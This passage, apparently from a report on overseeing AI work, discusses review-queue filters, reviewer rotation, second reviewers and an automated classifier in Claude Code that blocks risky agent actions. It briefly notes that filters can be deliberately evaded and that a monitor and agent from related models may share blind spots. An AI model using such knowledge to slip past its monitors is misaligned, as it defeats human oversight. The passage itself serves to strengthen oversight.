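Sending a reviewer fewer items may also help because errors become more common among the items she sees. Suppose a filter picks out 1,000 of 10,000 items, and these include 160 of the 200 errors. Now 16% of her items contain an error, instead of 2%. If she catches 70% of these errors, she stops 112. Reviewing everything would stop more only if she caught over 56% of the errors in the full queue. However, no one will see the 40 errors the filter misses, and someone who knows how it works could deliberately get errors past it.

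### Rotation and second reviewers

Mitchell and colleagues also propose enforced breaks, shorter shifts and moving people between tasks, including between work with and without AI. They draw on research about fatigue and automation, but did not test these measures on people who review AI work.

Whether rotating reviewers helps probably depends on why checking declined. A new reviewer should help if the previous one's attention had faded. But if the previous one stopped checking because he believed the AI was nearly always right, a new reviewer who has heard the same may not help. A new reviewer may also know less about the AI's typical errors.

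A second reviewer helps most when the two people miss different errors. If each misses a share *m* of the errors, and *r* is the correlation between their misses,

share that both miss = *m*² + *r* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

If two reviewers each miss 30% of errors, together they miss 9% when their misses are unrelated, 19.5% when the correlation is 0.5, and 30% when they always miss the same ones.

Trials of double reading have had mixed results. In Wolfe and colleagues' 2007 experiments, adding a second searcher helped little because people tended to miss the same targets. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* describes a later laboratory task with mammograms in which pairs missed significantly fewer targets than individuals. It also describes an experiment in which people missed fewer rare targets when each person looked for a different kind. For code, this might mean having one person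 check only for security holes and another only for wrong results. That would be easy to try, but the evidence comes from visual search.

The second person can also do a different job from the first. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* for at least three layers of oversight. One person might correct a single AI-written radiology report, another might watch for changes in the AI's performance across many cases, and a compliance officer might enforce legal requirements. Someone who looks at totals could notice problems that can't be seen in any single case, such as the useless labels that misled the physicians in the drug experiments. This proposal also rests on argument, but it addresses a weakness that planted errors in one person's queue can't reveal.

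### Automated screening instead of routine prompts

A developer can also have software decide on routine actions, so that a person sees few or none of them. In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate AI check allows actions it classifies as safe and blocks those it classifies as risky. After a block, Claude tries another approach or asks the user. If blocks recur, the program goes back to asking for approval.

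Anthropic itself ran the main comparison between the automated check and manual approval. The company used the dangerous commands from its test with paid testers recruited by a research vendor. The check blocked most of the dangerous commands the testers approved, and it did as well late in a session as early on.

This evidence comes from a trial, and the difference is too large to be due to chance. But Anthropic chose the commands and does not report how often the check blocked harmless ones in the same test. A check that blocks too much would still do well if tested only on dangerous commands.

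Anthropic also found serious unintended harm less often in real sessions that used the automated check. That comparison is weaker because it covered only sessions that the company's safety system had already flagged, an AI model judged the harm, and users were not randomly assigned to either kind of approval. Outside firms also tested the check against attacks, but did not compare it with human reviewers. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

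Automated screening still needs to be tested with planted errors, but it makes them much easier to use. A developer can run thousands of planted commands through the check without tiring anyone, so even a small decline in its accuracy after an update would be detectable. The commands still have to resemble the mistakes the agent will make. If the check and the agent come from related models, they may share blind spots, and test writers who don't know about those blind spots would have no reason to write commands that test for them.
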